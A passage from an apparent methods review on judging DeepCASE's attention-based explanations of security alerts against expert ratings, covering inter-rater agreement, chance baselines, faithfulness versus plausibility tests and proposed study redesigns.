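Small samples can also make unequal results look equal. If the average difference between the model and the second expert is 0, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.15, the model could still be considerably worse or better than the expert. Researchers who want to claim equality should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough independent incidents to rule out a difference that large.

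### The model's disagreement with itself

Retraining can change a model's explanations, so researchers should train the model several times and compare the relevance vectors from each pair of runs for the same alerts (five runs give ten pairs). They should report the result next to the human benchmark.

Comparing training runs with each other helps to explain a mismatch with the experts. If the runs have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other but only 0.75 with the experts, the model consistently differs from the experts, and retraining it won't help. If the runs reach only 0.75 with each other, much of the mismatch may come from randomness in training, and a single run's result could be high or low by chance.

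Researchers should compare each run with the experts separately instead of averaging the runs' scores first. Suppose one run gives all its weight to the download and another gives all of it to the certificate. Their cosines with expert 1 are 0.89 and 0.45, an average of 0.67. But the average of the two vectors has a cosine of 0.95 with expert 1, the same as expert 2's cosine with expert 1. Analysts would see that averaged explanation only if the security operations centre ran both models and combined them.

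Teuwen and colleagues trained DeepCASE five times on each dataset and pooled the similarities into one distribution, which doesn't show how much the runs differed. The 300 similarities come from five runs on the same 60 alerts, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

*Measuring intergroup agreement and disagreement* (2018) proposes a single index for comparing two groups of raters, which could be several experts and several runs of a model. The index is the cube root of the agreement within the first group times the agreement within the second times the agreement among all raters. If agreement is 0.7 among the experts, 0.9 among the runs and 0.6 among all raters, the index is 0.72. But making the runs more consistent with each other can raise the index even if they come no closer to the experts, so the three separate figures are more informative.

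## A security operations centre study worked through

When Teuwen and colleagues compared DeepCASE with experts, they mainly wanted to know whether label imbalance (the rarity of successful attacks among the alerts) makes the classifier less accurate. Their second question was whether it also makes the explanations worse, and they asked experts for relevance ratings to find out.

### Ten attacks among 24.5 million alerts

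The data came from an educational institution, where a security operations centre monitored desktop computers, servers and people's own devices. Between 29 March and 4 May 2022, the detection program Suricata raised about 24.5 million alerts on about 1,300 machines. The centre counts an alert as an incident only if it belongs to a successful attack, and there were no incidents in those five weeks.

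The study therefore used recordings of ten successful attacks. Researchers replayed them so that they looked like traffic from the institution's own network, which produced 616 incident alerts. Teuwen and colleagues then compared each alert with the recording of its attack to make sure that the attack, and not some trace of the replay, had triggered it. Without this check, a classifier could learn to recognise replays instead of attacks.

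Security operations centres often switch off detection rules that raise too many false alarms. Teuwen and colleagues imitated this by applying two versions of the centre's own rule filter to the old data. They also made a stricter version, which disabled a rule for every machine even if the centre had disabled it for only one. The strict filter removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts. They tuned DeepCASE, including its context limits, separately for each of the four datasets. The percentages in the table are averages over five training runs.

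| Rule filter | Non-incident alerts per incident alert | Context limits | Incident alerts labelled correctly | Incident alerts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,500 | 15 events, 1 day | 0.3% | 99.2% |
| Light | 5,500 | 10 events, 1 month | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 350 | 20 events, 1 day | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Strict | 130 | 15 events, 1 week | 71.7% | 28.3% |

All the incident alerts fell in the 80% of the data set aside for testing. The researchers copied some of them into the training data until incident alerts were about equally common in both parts. This would take about 154 copies (616 × 20/80), so DeepCASE had already trained on roughly a quarter of the incident alerts in the test. Its training data didn't include the experts' ratings, but training on these alerts may have improved its attention weights. Teuwen and colleagues accept that the copying may inflate performance,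 and point out that it does so in every dataset. Datasets can therefore still be compared with each other, but the copying may still favour DeepCASE in a comparison with a second expert.

### The ratings and the results

Expert 1 rated only the incident alerts, because the millions of others were too many to rate. That still meant rating hundreds of contexts, and expert 2 rated a random 11% of them.

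Teuwen and colleagues don't give the number of contexts that both experts rated. If expert 1 rated each of the 616 alerts once, 11% is about 68. The number would be smaller if expert 1 rated identical contexts only once, and larger if each dataset had its own set of ratings. They also mention a researcher who did the same task, but don't make clear whether this was expert 2 or a third person. This matters because a member of the research team may have an idea of what DeepCASE tends to highlight.

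With five training runs pooled, there are up to 3,080 cosine similarities for each dataset. Besides plotting their distribution, Teuwen and colleagues give these figures in the text:

| | Experts 1 and 2 | DeepCASE and expert 1, unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| Identical vectors | about 40% | about 25% |
| High similarity | more than 60% above 0.8 | about 50% at 0.75 or more |
| Low similarity | about 20% below 0.4 | about 30% at 0.25 or less |

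Only the 30% figure is explicitly for the unfiltered data, but the other two DeepCASE figures seem to be as well. After rule filtering, DeepCASE's vectors were usually closer to expert 1's, and the strict filter appeared to do better than the light one. The results for the filtered data appear only in a plot, with no percentages in the text.

### Two conclusions about the same ratings

In the appendix, Teuwen and colleagues conclude that expert 1's ratings are "a good baseline", because expert 2 independently produced similar vectors for most of the sample. In the discussion, they write that they can't draw strong conclusions about DeepCASE's explanations, because the experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with expert 1.

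If the ratings are a good reference, most of the 30% with very low similarity are DeepCASE's mistakes, which is how the results section interprets them. But if a second expert matches the ratings no better than DeepCASE does, the same mismatches could be differences of opinion, and the improvement after filtering would also be harder to interpret.

The printed figures don't fit the description "about as much", at least for the unfiltered data. The experts gave identical vectors 15 percentage points more often than DeepCASE and expert 1 did. The other two rows use different cut-offs for the two comparisons, but the difference understates the experts' lead. The experts exceeded 0.8 more often than DeepCASE reached 0.75, and DeepCASE fell to 0.25 or below more often than the experts fell below 0.4.

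The figures also put limits on the average similarities. For the experts, 40% of the similarities are 1, about 20% are between 0.8 and 1, 20% between 0.4 and 0.8, and 20% between 0 and 0.4. Their average is therefore between 0.64, if every similarity is at the bottom of its range, and 0.84, if every one is at the top. The same calculation for DeepCASE on unfiltered data gives 0.49 to 0.73. The two averages could only be equal if the experts' similarities were mostly near the bottom of each range and DeepCASE's mostly near the top.

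The remark in the discussion may refer to the filtered data, where DeepCASE did better. If so, it is more interesting than it sounds, because it would mean that DeepCASE reaches the level of a second expert once the centre has switched off its noisiest rules.

The caution is still justified, mainly because the sample was small. If alerts within an attack have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, the 68 alerts from ten attacks contain as much information as 17 independent ones. The 95% interval for the experts' 40% then runs from 21% to 63%, which includes DeepCASE's 25%. The experts' low similarities amount to about 14 alerts, roughly what two attacks would contribute, so two confusing attacks could account for all of them. A list of similarities by attack would show whether they do.

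### Matches that may be trivial

The study has no chance baseline and no chance-corrected coefficient, so it's unclear how high a similarity an uninformative explanation would have reached. If an expert considers two of three event types equally relevant and the third irrelevant, giving all three the same score yields a cosine of 0.82. Teuwen and colleagues take anything above 0.8 as a sign of high agreement between the experts.

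The exact matches with DeepCASE are odd, because the softmax function never produces a weight of exactly 0. If expert 1 gave one event type a rating of 1 and another a rating of 0, DeepCASE could come very close to that vector but not match it. Rounding may explain some of the matches, since a weight very close to 0 can round to 0.

Some of this agreement, however, may come from contexts that contain only one type of event. When such a context is full, the cosine is always 1, both between DeepCASE and an expert and between two experts, unless an expert rated the event 0. A noisy rule can easily fill all 15 places with copies of the same alert. The published figures don't show how many of the 25% and the 40% are matches of this kind. Plotting the results again without single-event-type contexts would show how much agreement remains.

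### Contexts in which nothing was relevant

The experts struggled most with contexts that had no relevant event. Teuwen and colleagues deserve credit for asking for this feedback and publishing it, but they don't report how many such contexts there were, whether the experts could answer "none", or how they analysed contexts where every event was rated zero.

The rule could change the main result. Suppose that 27 of the 68 double-rated alerts had identical vectors and 14 had a similarity below 0.4. Suppose also that in seven of those 14, both experts rated every event 0 and the software recorded a similarity of 0. Counting these seven as agreement would raise the share of identical vectors from 40% to 50% and lower the share below 0.4 from 21% to 10%.

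DeepCASE can't benefit from such a correction because it can't indicate that nothing is relevant. If the software recorded zeros, every alert for which expert 1 found nothing relevant would be among the 30% with very low similarity, even though DeepCASE had no correct evidence to pick.

The problem was probably worst in the unfiltered data, where routine alerts could fill all 15 places and leave the expert nothing to mark. Some of the improvement after filtering may just mean that fewer contexts lacked evidence.

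The 14-page workshop paper by Teuwen and colleagues also leaves out the wording of the experts' instructions. Parts of the work come from *DeepDIVE: Evaluating DeepCASE on Dataset Imbalance & Validity of Explanations*, a master's thesis by Sam Baggen, the paper's second author. Eindhoven University of Technology dates the thesis to November 2024 and lists it with a file in its research portal. For anyone building on the ratings, the thesis is the first place to look for the instructions and the rule for zeros.

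### Filtering also changed what the experts were rating

Teuwen and colleagues conclude that rule filtering helps DeepCASE give correct explanations. But filtering changes the contexts of the incident alerts as well as the training data, because older events replace the ones it deletes. The context limit also changed, from 15 events within a day on the unfiltered data to 15 events within a week after strict filtering. The similarities for different datasets are therefore based on different lists of events, and it isn't clear how expert 1's ratings covered events that appear only in the filtered versions.

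Different lists can raise the similarity without any improvement in the model. If a context has five event types and the expert considers one relevant, equal scores for all five have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the expert's ratings. If the filter removes three of the irrelevant types and no new type takes their place, the similarity rises to 0.71, although equal scores are as uninformative as before. Filtering can also make the comparison harder. If copies of one noisy alert had filled the context, any rating above 0 would have given a perfect match, and filtering would bring in more types. A separate chance baseline for each dataset would show which effect was larger.

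Teuwen and colleagues handled this problem much better for the labels. They built four kinds of control dataset that changed some properties of the data and kept others fixed, then used a regression to separate the effects. Label imbalance had a coefficient of −1.03, while the other coefficients were at most 0.04 in absolute value. They had to leave out the imbalance between event types because it was too closely related to other variables, and they acknowledge that it may explain part of the effect.

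The study didn't use the control datasets for explanations, because these can contain different events, which would have needed new ratings. The study therefore has much weaker evidence that imbalance harms the explanations than that it harms the labels.

One kind of control dataset could probably have avoided the extra work. The researchers built it by removing randomly chosen non-incident alerts from the set of cases, each with its context, and keeping every incident alert. As long as the limits on length and time stay the same, each incident alert should keep its context, and expert 1's ratings would still apply. On the smallest dataset of this kind, DeepCASE left 27.2% of the incident alerts without a label, almost the same as the 28.3% after strict rule filtering. Comparing DeepCASE's attention weights on that dataset with the existing ratings would have shown whether reducing the imbalance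 improves explanations when the contexts don't change.

### Explanations without a verdict

On the unfiltered data, DeepCASE left an average of 610 of about 615 incident alerts without a label. Of the remaining five, it labelled three wrongly and two correctly. Teuwen and colleagues don't specify whether their comparison includes the attention weights of alerts without a label.

If the comparison includes alerts that DeepCASE didn't label, about 99% of the explanations for the unfiltered data don't explain any verdict, compared with 28% after strict filtering. The weights could still help an analyst who has to judge these alerts by hand, but that is a different use from explaining a verdict. If the comparison leaves these alerts out, the results for the unfiltered data are based on about 25 similarities, from five alerts in each of five runs. Either way, part of the difference between the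 datasets comes from which alerts DeepCASE labelled.

The study's main performance measure for the labels counts an unlabelled incident alert as a success, because an analyst will still look at it. It also penalises DeepCASE for passing on harmless alerts. This is a sensible way to measure workload, and fairer than ignoring rejected alerts, but DeepCASE can score well while giving very few verdicts on real attacks.

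The experts rated no non-incident alerts, although these make up nearly all the alerts that DeepCASE labels. On the unfiltered data, it correctly labelled more than 19 million of them. Nobody will read the explanations for most of those, so the explanations for false alarms matter more. After strict filtering, DeepCASE labelled an average of 502 alerts as incidents, of which 61 were harmless. An analyst would read the explanations for all 502, and good explanations could help the analyst spot the 61 quickly. The study can't show whether DeepCASE's explanations do that.

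### A redesign with the same number of ratings

If expert 1 rated 616 contexts and expert 2 rated 68, the study needed 684 ratings of whole contexts. Three experts who rate 228 contexts each would produce the same number. They could divide their time like this:

| Material | Contexts per expert | Ratings by three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Four incident alerts from each of 30 attacks, unfiltered contexts | 120 | 360 |
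| Filtered contexts for 40 of these alerts | 40 | 120 |
| False alarms that DeepCASE labels as incidents | 40 | 120 |
| Pilot round | 10 | 30 |
| Contexts rated a second time | 18 | 54 |
| Total | 228 | 684 |

The largest gain comes from using more attacks. With the same correlation of 0.5, 120 alerts from 30 attacks are equivalent to 48 independent ones, compared with about 17 for the 68 alerts that both experts may have rated. This would take no more of the experts' time, but the researchers would have to find and replay 20 more attacks and check the resulting alerts.

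Including a third expert adds no rating work overall here, since expert 1 no longer has to rate everything. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, note that little is known about which information junior analysts consider in an investigation, and when, so it is risky to assume that any two people represent the rest of their centre.

The researchers should choose the three based on the pilot round, not seniority. In the field study by Moosmann and colleagues, an analyst with more than ten years of experience in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while one who had rated their own skills as low gave several good ones. The better analysts compared several log fields and looked for related events, habits that a pilot round can reveal.

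The experts would use a form like the instruction sheet above, without knowing which alerts are false alarms.

For the 120 main alerts, the context limits would stay fixed at, say, 15 events and one day. The researchers would train DeepCASE on several versions of the data, each with more non-incident alerts removed at random, and compare each trained model's explanations with the same expert ratings. Any change in similarity would have to come from the training data. The 40 filtered contexts would separately show what happens when the events themselves change. The experts should see the filtered versions a few weeks after the unfiltered ones.

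As described earlier, the analysis would use a margin fixed in advance, baselines from equal scores and shuffled ratings, and intervals based on resampling whole attacks. The researchers would also report results separately for alerts with and without a label, for contexts with only one event type, and for contexts where an expert answered "none".

Parts of this analysis need no new ratings. Teuwen and colleagues have archived their code and an anonymised copy of the alerts, and offer to share both with researchers. They don't list the experts' ratings in the archive, but anyone who also obtained them could add the baselines, separate the trivial matches and run the comparison on the randomly reduced data.

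## What expert ratings can and cannot serve as ground truth for

More attacks and a third expert would make the DeepCASE comparison more precise, but it would still measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Why a match is weak evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgement to test faithfulness, and their objection also applies to human reference answers. An explanation method should work just as well when the model is wrong, but reference answers reflect what people think the model should do. An explanation that accurately describes a model's mistake therefore scores badly against them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

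In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how far a model's evidence can differ from a person's. They trained a language model on reading tests with a document, a question and four possible answers, and it got 65.7% of the answers right. When they blanked out the questions, the model's answer stayed the same 64.0% of the time. Most people would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model might give it hardly any weight.

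The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, since the document and answer options may have been enough without them. Ju and colleagues don't dismiss human markings entirely either. Most attribution methods don't use such markings, so when the scores match them, the information probably came from the model. But it could also come from the method. For example, a method that gives rare events high scores would agree with experts who find rare events suspicious, whatever the model does. One way to check is to apply the method to an untrained copy of the model. If the match with the experts is just as good, it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

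A mismatch is even harder to interpret. Suppose researchers recorded all their training attacks on a machine that always ran a software-update check beforehand, and the model learned to recognise attacks by that check. A faithful explanation of the office computer's alert might then be (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with expert 1's ratings. A false explanation that gives weight only to suspicious-sounding events, (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.99. If the researchers chose the explanation method that better matched the expert's ratings, they would discard the one that could have revealed the model's fault.

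### Right and wrong labels, matching and differing explanations

It helps to look at the explanation together with the label. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, sort a classifier's cases by whether the label is right and whether the explanation looks reasonable. For alerts, the four combinations could mean the following:

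| Label | Explanation compared with expert | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches | The model used the expert's evidence, or the explanation is plausible but false |
| Right | Differs | The model used a shortcut or found evidence the expert missed, or the explanation is false |
| Wrong | Matches | The model used sensible evidence but reached the wrong conclusion, or the explanation is false |
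| Wrong | Differs | Irrelevant events misled the model, or the explanation is false |

In Gao and colleagues' examples, a classifier labels people in photographs as men or women. It labels one man correctly, but the explanation highlights his bicycle, which suggests that the classifier used a shortcut. It labels another man as a woman even though the explanation highlights his beard.

Some differences between an explanation and the expert's ratings matter more than others. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanations that cover only part of what people marked from those that include extra material. If a classifier labels a dog correctly and the explanation highlights only the dog's face, the difference is probably nothing to worry about. The equivalent for an alert would be an explanation that includes the download but leaves out the certificate. An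 explanation that highlights none of the events the expert rated relevant deserves a closer look.

For a security operations centre, the most dangerous combination may be a wrong label with an explanation that matches the expert ratings. Suppose an administrator downloads a legitimate tool and the model classifies the resulting alert as an attack. Experts who see only the event list might also consider the download suspicious. The explanation would then get a high similarity score and make an analyst more likely to accept a false alarm.

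Both sorting schemes assume that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. Boggust and colleagues treat the reliability of attribution methods as a separate issue. The table is therefore useful for choosing which alerts to investigate, but in every row the explanation may be false until someone tests its faithfulness.

### When a match is useful in itself

An analyst with a long queue may not care how a neural network reached its output. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that end users cared more about practical comprehensibility than technical fidelity, and argues that explanations can leave out algorithmic detail when this helps people understand.

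Expert ratings are a reasonable reference if the purpose is to show analysts where to look first. The claim is then that an experienced analyst would check the highlighted events, which can be true regardless of how the classifier reached its output. But the model's scores are only worth showing if they beat a fixed list of suspicious event types, and the baseline of shuffled ratings can help check this.

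How the centre presents the scores also matters. "Events worth checking" is an accurate heading for them, but "why the model flagged this alert" is a claim about the model that the ratings can't support. Analysts who believe that claim may trust the model's verdict too much. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites research in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

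Researchers can check for this problem by calculating similarity separately for right and wrong verdicts. If the average is 0.8 for both, a sensible-looking explanation doesn't help analysts spot the model's mistakes.

### Analysts who are right about the alert but not the cause

Experts can be wrong even about the alert itself. In Moosmann and colleagues' field study, analysts made the correct decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations for correct decisions matched the root cause. They had their usual tools, including a database of the centre's machines, but couldn't consult each other.

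Results varied widely between cases. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, helped by a database entry that identified the scanner. Nine correctly dismissed an alarm caused by an unstable wireless connection, but only three of them knew the cause.

Neither experience nor confidence corresponded to the quality of the explanations. The three best analysts had previously worked in IT support, networks and software development. One of the three weakest was very confident and finished in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed. With only six cases per person, this evidence is largely anecdotal.

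The study also shows that free-text answers are hard to mark. Three reviewers agreed on 82% of their assessments. In a case about permitted developer traffic, the only accepted explanation was "developer test", which one reviewer had initially rejected as too vague. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu" and got no credit, although the researchers call the answer "not strictly incorrect". They acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly.

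Relevance ratings avoid the problem of wording, but they don't record the expert's reason. Those two analysts might have given the same events the same ratings, so close agreement on events can hide a misunderstanding. The real cause may also be missing from the list of events. A firewall rule or a machine's role is not a context event, so an expert who knows that one of these explains the alert may correctly rate every event 0. An expert can also give a 0 by mistake. Many analysts in the study complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database.

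*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychology research showing that people may have no direct access to what shaped their judgements. They can even give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly changed. This is another reason not to treat ratings as a record of how experts decide, and to ask experts which events matter to the alert instead of which ones influenced them.

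A practical compromise is to ask the experts for written reasons on perhaps 20 alerts with a documented cause. If they agree about the events but give incompatible reasons, their ratings can still show which events deserve attention but are a poor reference for why the alerts were raised.

### Disagreement without error

Two experts can also disagree without either being wrong. One may suspect an attack because of the program download and the other because of the self-signed certificate, and either event may be enough to justify the suspicion.

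Legal experts also disagree about which passages matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2023), two human-rights lawyers read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of 76 alleged violations, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction. The average kappa between their highlights was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56.

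The true average kappa may be slightly higher. For three allegations, both lawyers found nothing relevant, which is complete agreement, but no allegation in the results has a kappa above 0.56. If the software scored these three as 0 when they should have been 1, correcting them would raise the average to about 0.28.

Xu and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the European Convention on Human Rights itself, whose drafters deliberately used abstract wording that leaves room for several valid arguments. But the clearest source of disagreement was missing information about what the applicants had alleged. The average kappa was only 0.09 for allegations that the court's database had omitted and 0.15 for those about the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts. Researchers should therefore rule out unclear instructions before they conclude that experts have legitimately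 different views.

The models agreed with the lawyers even less, with kappas of about 0.12 for one lawyer and 0.09 for the other. Models that were also given the relevant article of the Convention predicted outcomes better, with an F1 score of about 0.74 instead of 0.66, but their explanations were no closer to the lawyers' highlights. The models may have reached correct predictions for the wrong reasons, as Xu and colleagues suggest, or they may have used relevant passages that the attribution method failed to identify.

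For alerts, a short follow-up can distinguish two valid lines of evidence from a real dispute. After all the ratings are in, researchers show each expert only the events that the other marked and ask whether those would be enough to suspect an attack. If both say yes, the alert has two acceptable explanations. If expert 1 says that the certificate proves nothing, the experts disagree about the evidence.

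Merging the ratings into one answer hides this difference and can give the wrong model a higher score. Suppose one expert gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the other gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and each considers the other's event sufficient. Model A gives all its weight to the download, and model B splits its weight equally between the download and the certificate.

| Comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
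| Cosine with the experts' average rating | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Average of the cosines with each expert | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with the closer expert | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Only the last method gives model A full credit for an explanation that both experts would accept. It also makes a match by chance more likely. A model that picks one of the five events at random has a 20% chance of matching a particular expert and a 40% chance of matching one of the two, so the chance baseline has to use the same method.

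Graded ratings that combine several people's markings are another option, but the evidence for them is mixed. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers to focus on the words people had marked, using either majority votes or graded scores. They then measured how well the classifiers ranked the marked words. On the English posts, the better of two graded versions of one method raised this measure from 0.753 to 0.798. On the Portuguese comments, which had only two annotators, it lowered the measure from 0.831 to 0.814. Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

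Researchers should always keep and publish each expert's ratings, because readers can merge them later but can't recover them from an average.

### Removing the top-scored events

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's input and observing how its output changes. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence after they remove the top-scored events, and sufficiency, the drop when they keep only those events. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near 0.

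Suppose a model assigns an alert a 90% probability of being an attack, and the explanation lists the download and the certificate. Removing both lowers the probability to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Keeping only those two leaves it at 85%, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Removing two random events instead provides a baseline.

The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example of a model that needs either the download or the certificate, an explanation that lists only the download has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, because the certificate keeps the probability at 90%. Listing both events raises comprehensiveness to 0.80. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such conflicts, where the choice of test partly determines which explanation seems more faithful.

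The way researchers remove the evidence matters too. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, Marg considers likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE scores phrases by covering the rest of the sentence with filler. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Change to the review | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
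|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Cover the unimportant words with filler | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled how it works. Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar the tested method is to it. They would not use such tests to rank methods. That seems too strict for a basic check, because an explanation has a problem if removing its top events never affects the output more than removing random ones. But small differences between methods' scores mean little, and researchers should choose at least two ways of removing events before they see any results.

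With alerts, removing an event can also create a context that would never occur on a real network, and the model's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs as a common cause of failure in attribution methods. For DeepCASE, researchers would also need to decide whether to repeat the attention query after removing an event, because repeating it could move weight to the remaining events and restore the prediction.

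Explanations that score higher on faithfulness may be less plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared three types of highlights, and the type that did best overall showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, and agreement with human markings. Researchers should report faithfulness and plausibility as separate scores.

### Planting known evidence

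Researchers know more about what a model relies on if they add the clues themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) put pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added false clues, such as a coloured square that usually indicated the type of clothing. The models did worse when the clues became random, which confirmed that they had relied on the clues.

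Dembinsky and colleagues then trained the models to produce explanations that focused on the clothes. This raised the share of importance that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random clues by no more than 1.6 points. Training on pictures without backgrounds raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Even these gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the training settings that did best on the same test. Explanations can evidently move much closer to human judgement while the model's behaviour hardly changes.

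A version for alerts could work like this:

1. Choose a harmless event type and insert it before 95% of the training alerts of one type, but only 5% of the others.
2. Train the model, then insert the event at random in the test data. If performance doesn't fall compared with test data that keep the original pattern, the model isn't relying on the event and the test can't continue.
3. On test alerts that contain the event, count how often the attribution method gives it the highest score.

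Experts would rate the planted event 0, so a faithful explanation should differ from their rating. With DeepCASE, the event must help to predict the alert's type, because that is what the network learns to predict. Passing this test shows that the method can detect a simple, strong shortcut, but a natural shortcut may involve several events and be much harder to find.

### Testing analysts' decisions

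Neither ratings nor faithfulness tests show whether explanations help analysts. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested this in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. Their 159 participants, most of them students, had to decide whether each "alert", a positive prediction by a classifier, was correct.

In the first experiment, 102 students judged predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, seeing each case first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. Their accuracy was 59% without explanations and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more.

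In the second experiment, 57 participants judged predictions about school grades. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant benefit from the explanations, although the explanations affected people's reasoning. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the explanation mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. The researchers also measured how closely the explanations matched human intuition. They found no evidence that a closer match made explanations more useful, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out such an effect.

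These participants weren't security analysts, and income and grades are much more familiar than network events. Later studies with working analysts have been small. Moosmann and colleagues mention two. In Eriksson and Grov's 2022 study, 10 analysts assessed SHAP and LIME explanations. In a 2024 study by Kersten and colleagues, four analysts tried out an investigation tool and got 36 of 40 decisions right.

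A trial for DeepCASE could give analysts some alerts with the real explanation, some with an explanation taken from another alert, and some with none. Comparing results for the real and borrowed explanations would show whether any benefit comes from the content or from having any explanation at all. The trial should include many alerts that the model gets wrong, because an explanation that makes analysts agree with the model will seem helpful whenever the model is right.

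Such a trial needs many decisions. With 240 independent decisions per condition and about 83% of them correct, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions is roughly plus or minus seven percentage points. In practice it would be wider, because the same analysts judge many alerts, so their decisions aren't independent. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional text classifier illustrates.

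### Which claim needs which evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Experts at this centre consider the top-scored events relevant | Relevance ratings, a second labelling and a chance baseline |
| Experts elsewhere would agree | Ratings from other centres |
| The experts understand what caused the alert | Written reasons, checked against a documented cause |
| An event was part of the attack | A forensic investigation or a recording of the attack |
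| The model relied on the top-scored events | Deletion tests with several ways of removing events, supported by planted evidence |
| The model depends on a particular shortcut | A drop in performance when the shortcut no longer predicts the answer |
| The explanations improve decisions | A trial with and without explanations that includes wrong verdicts |
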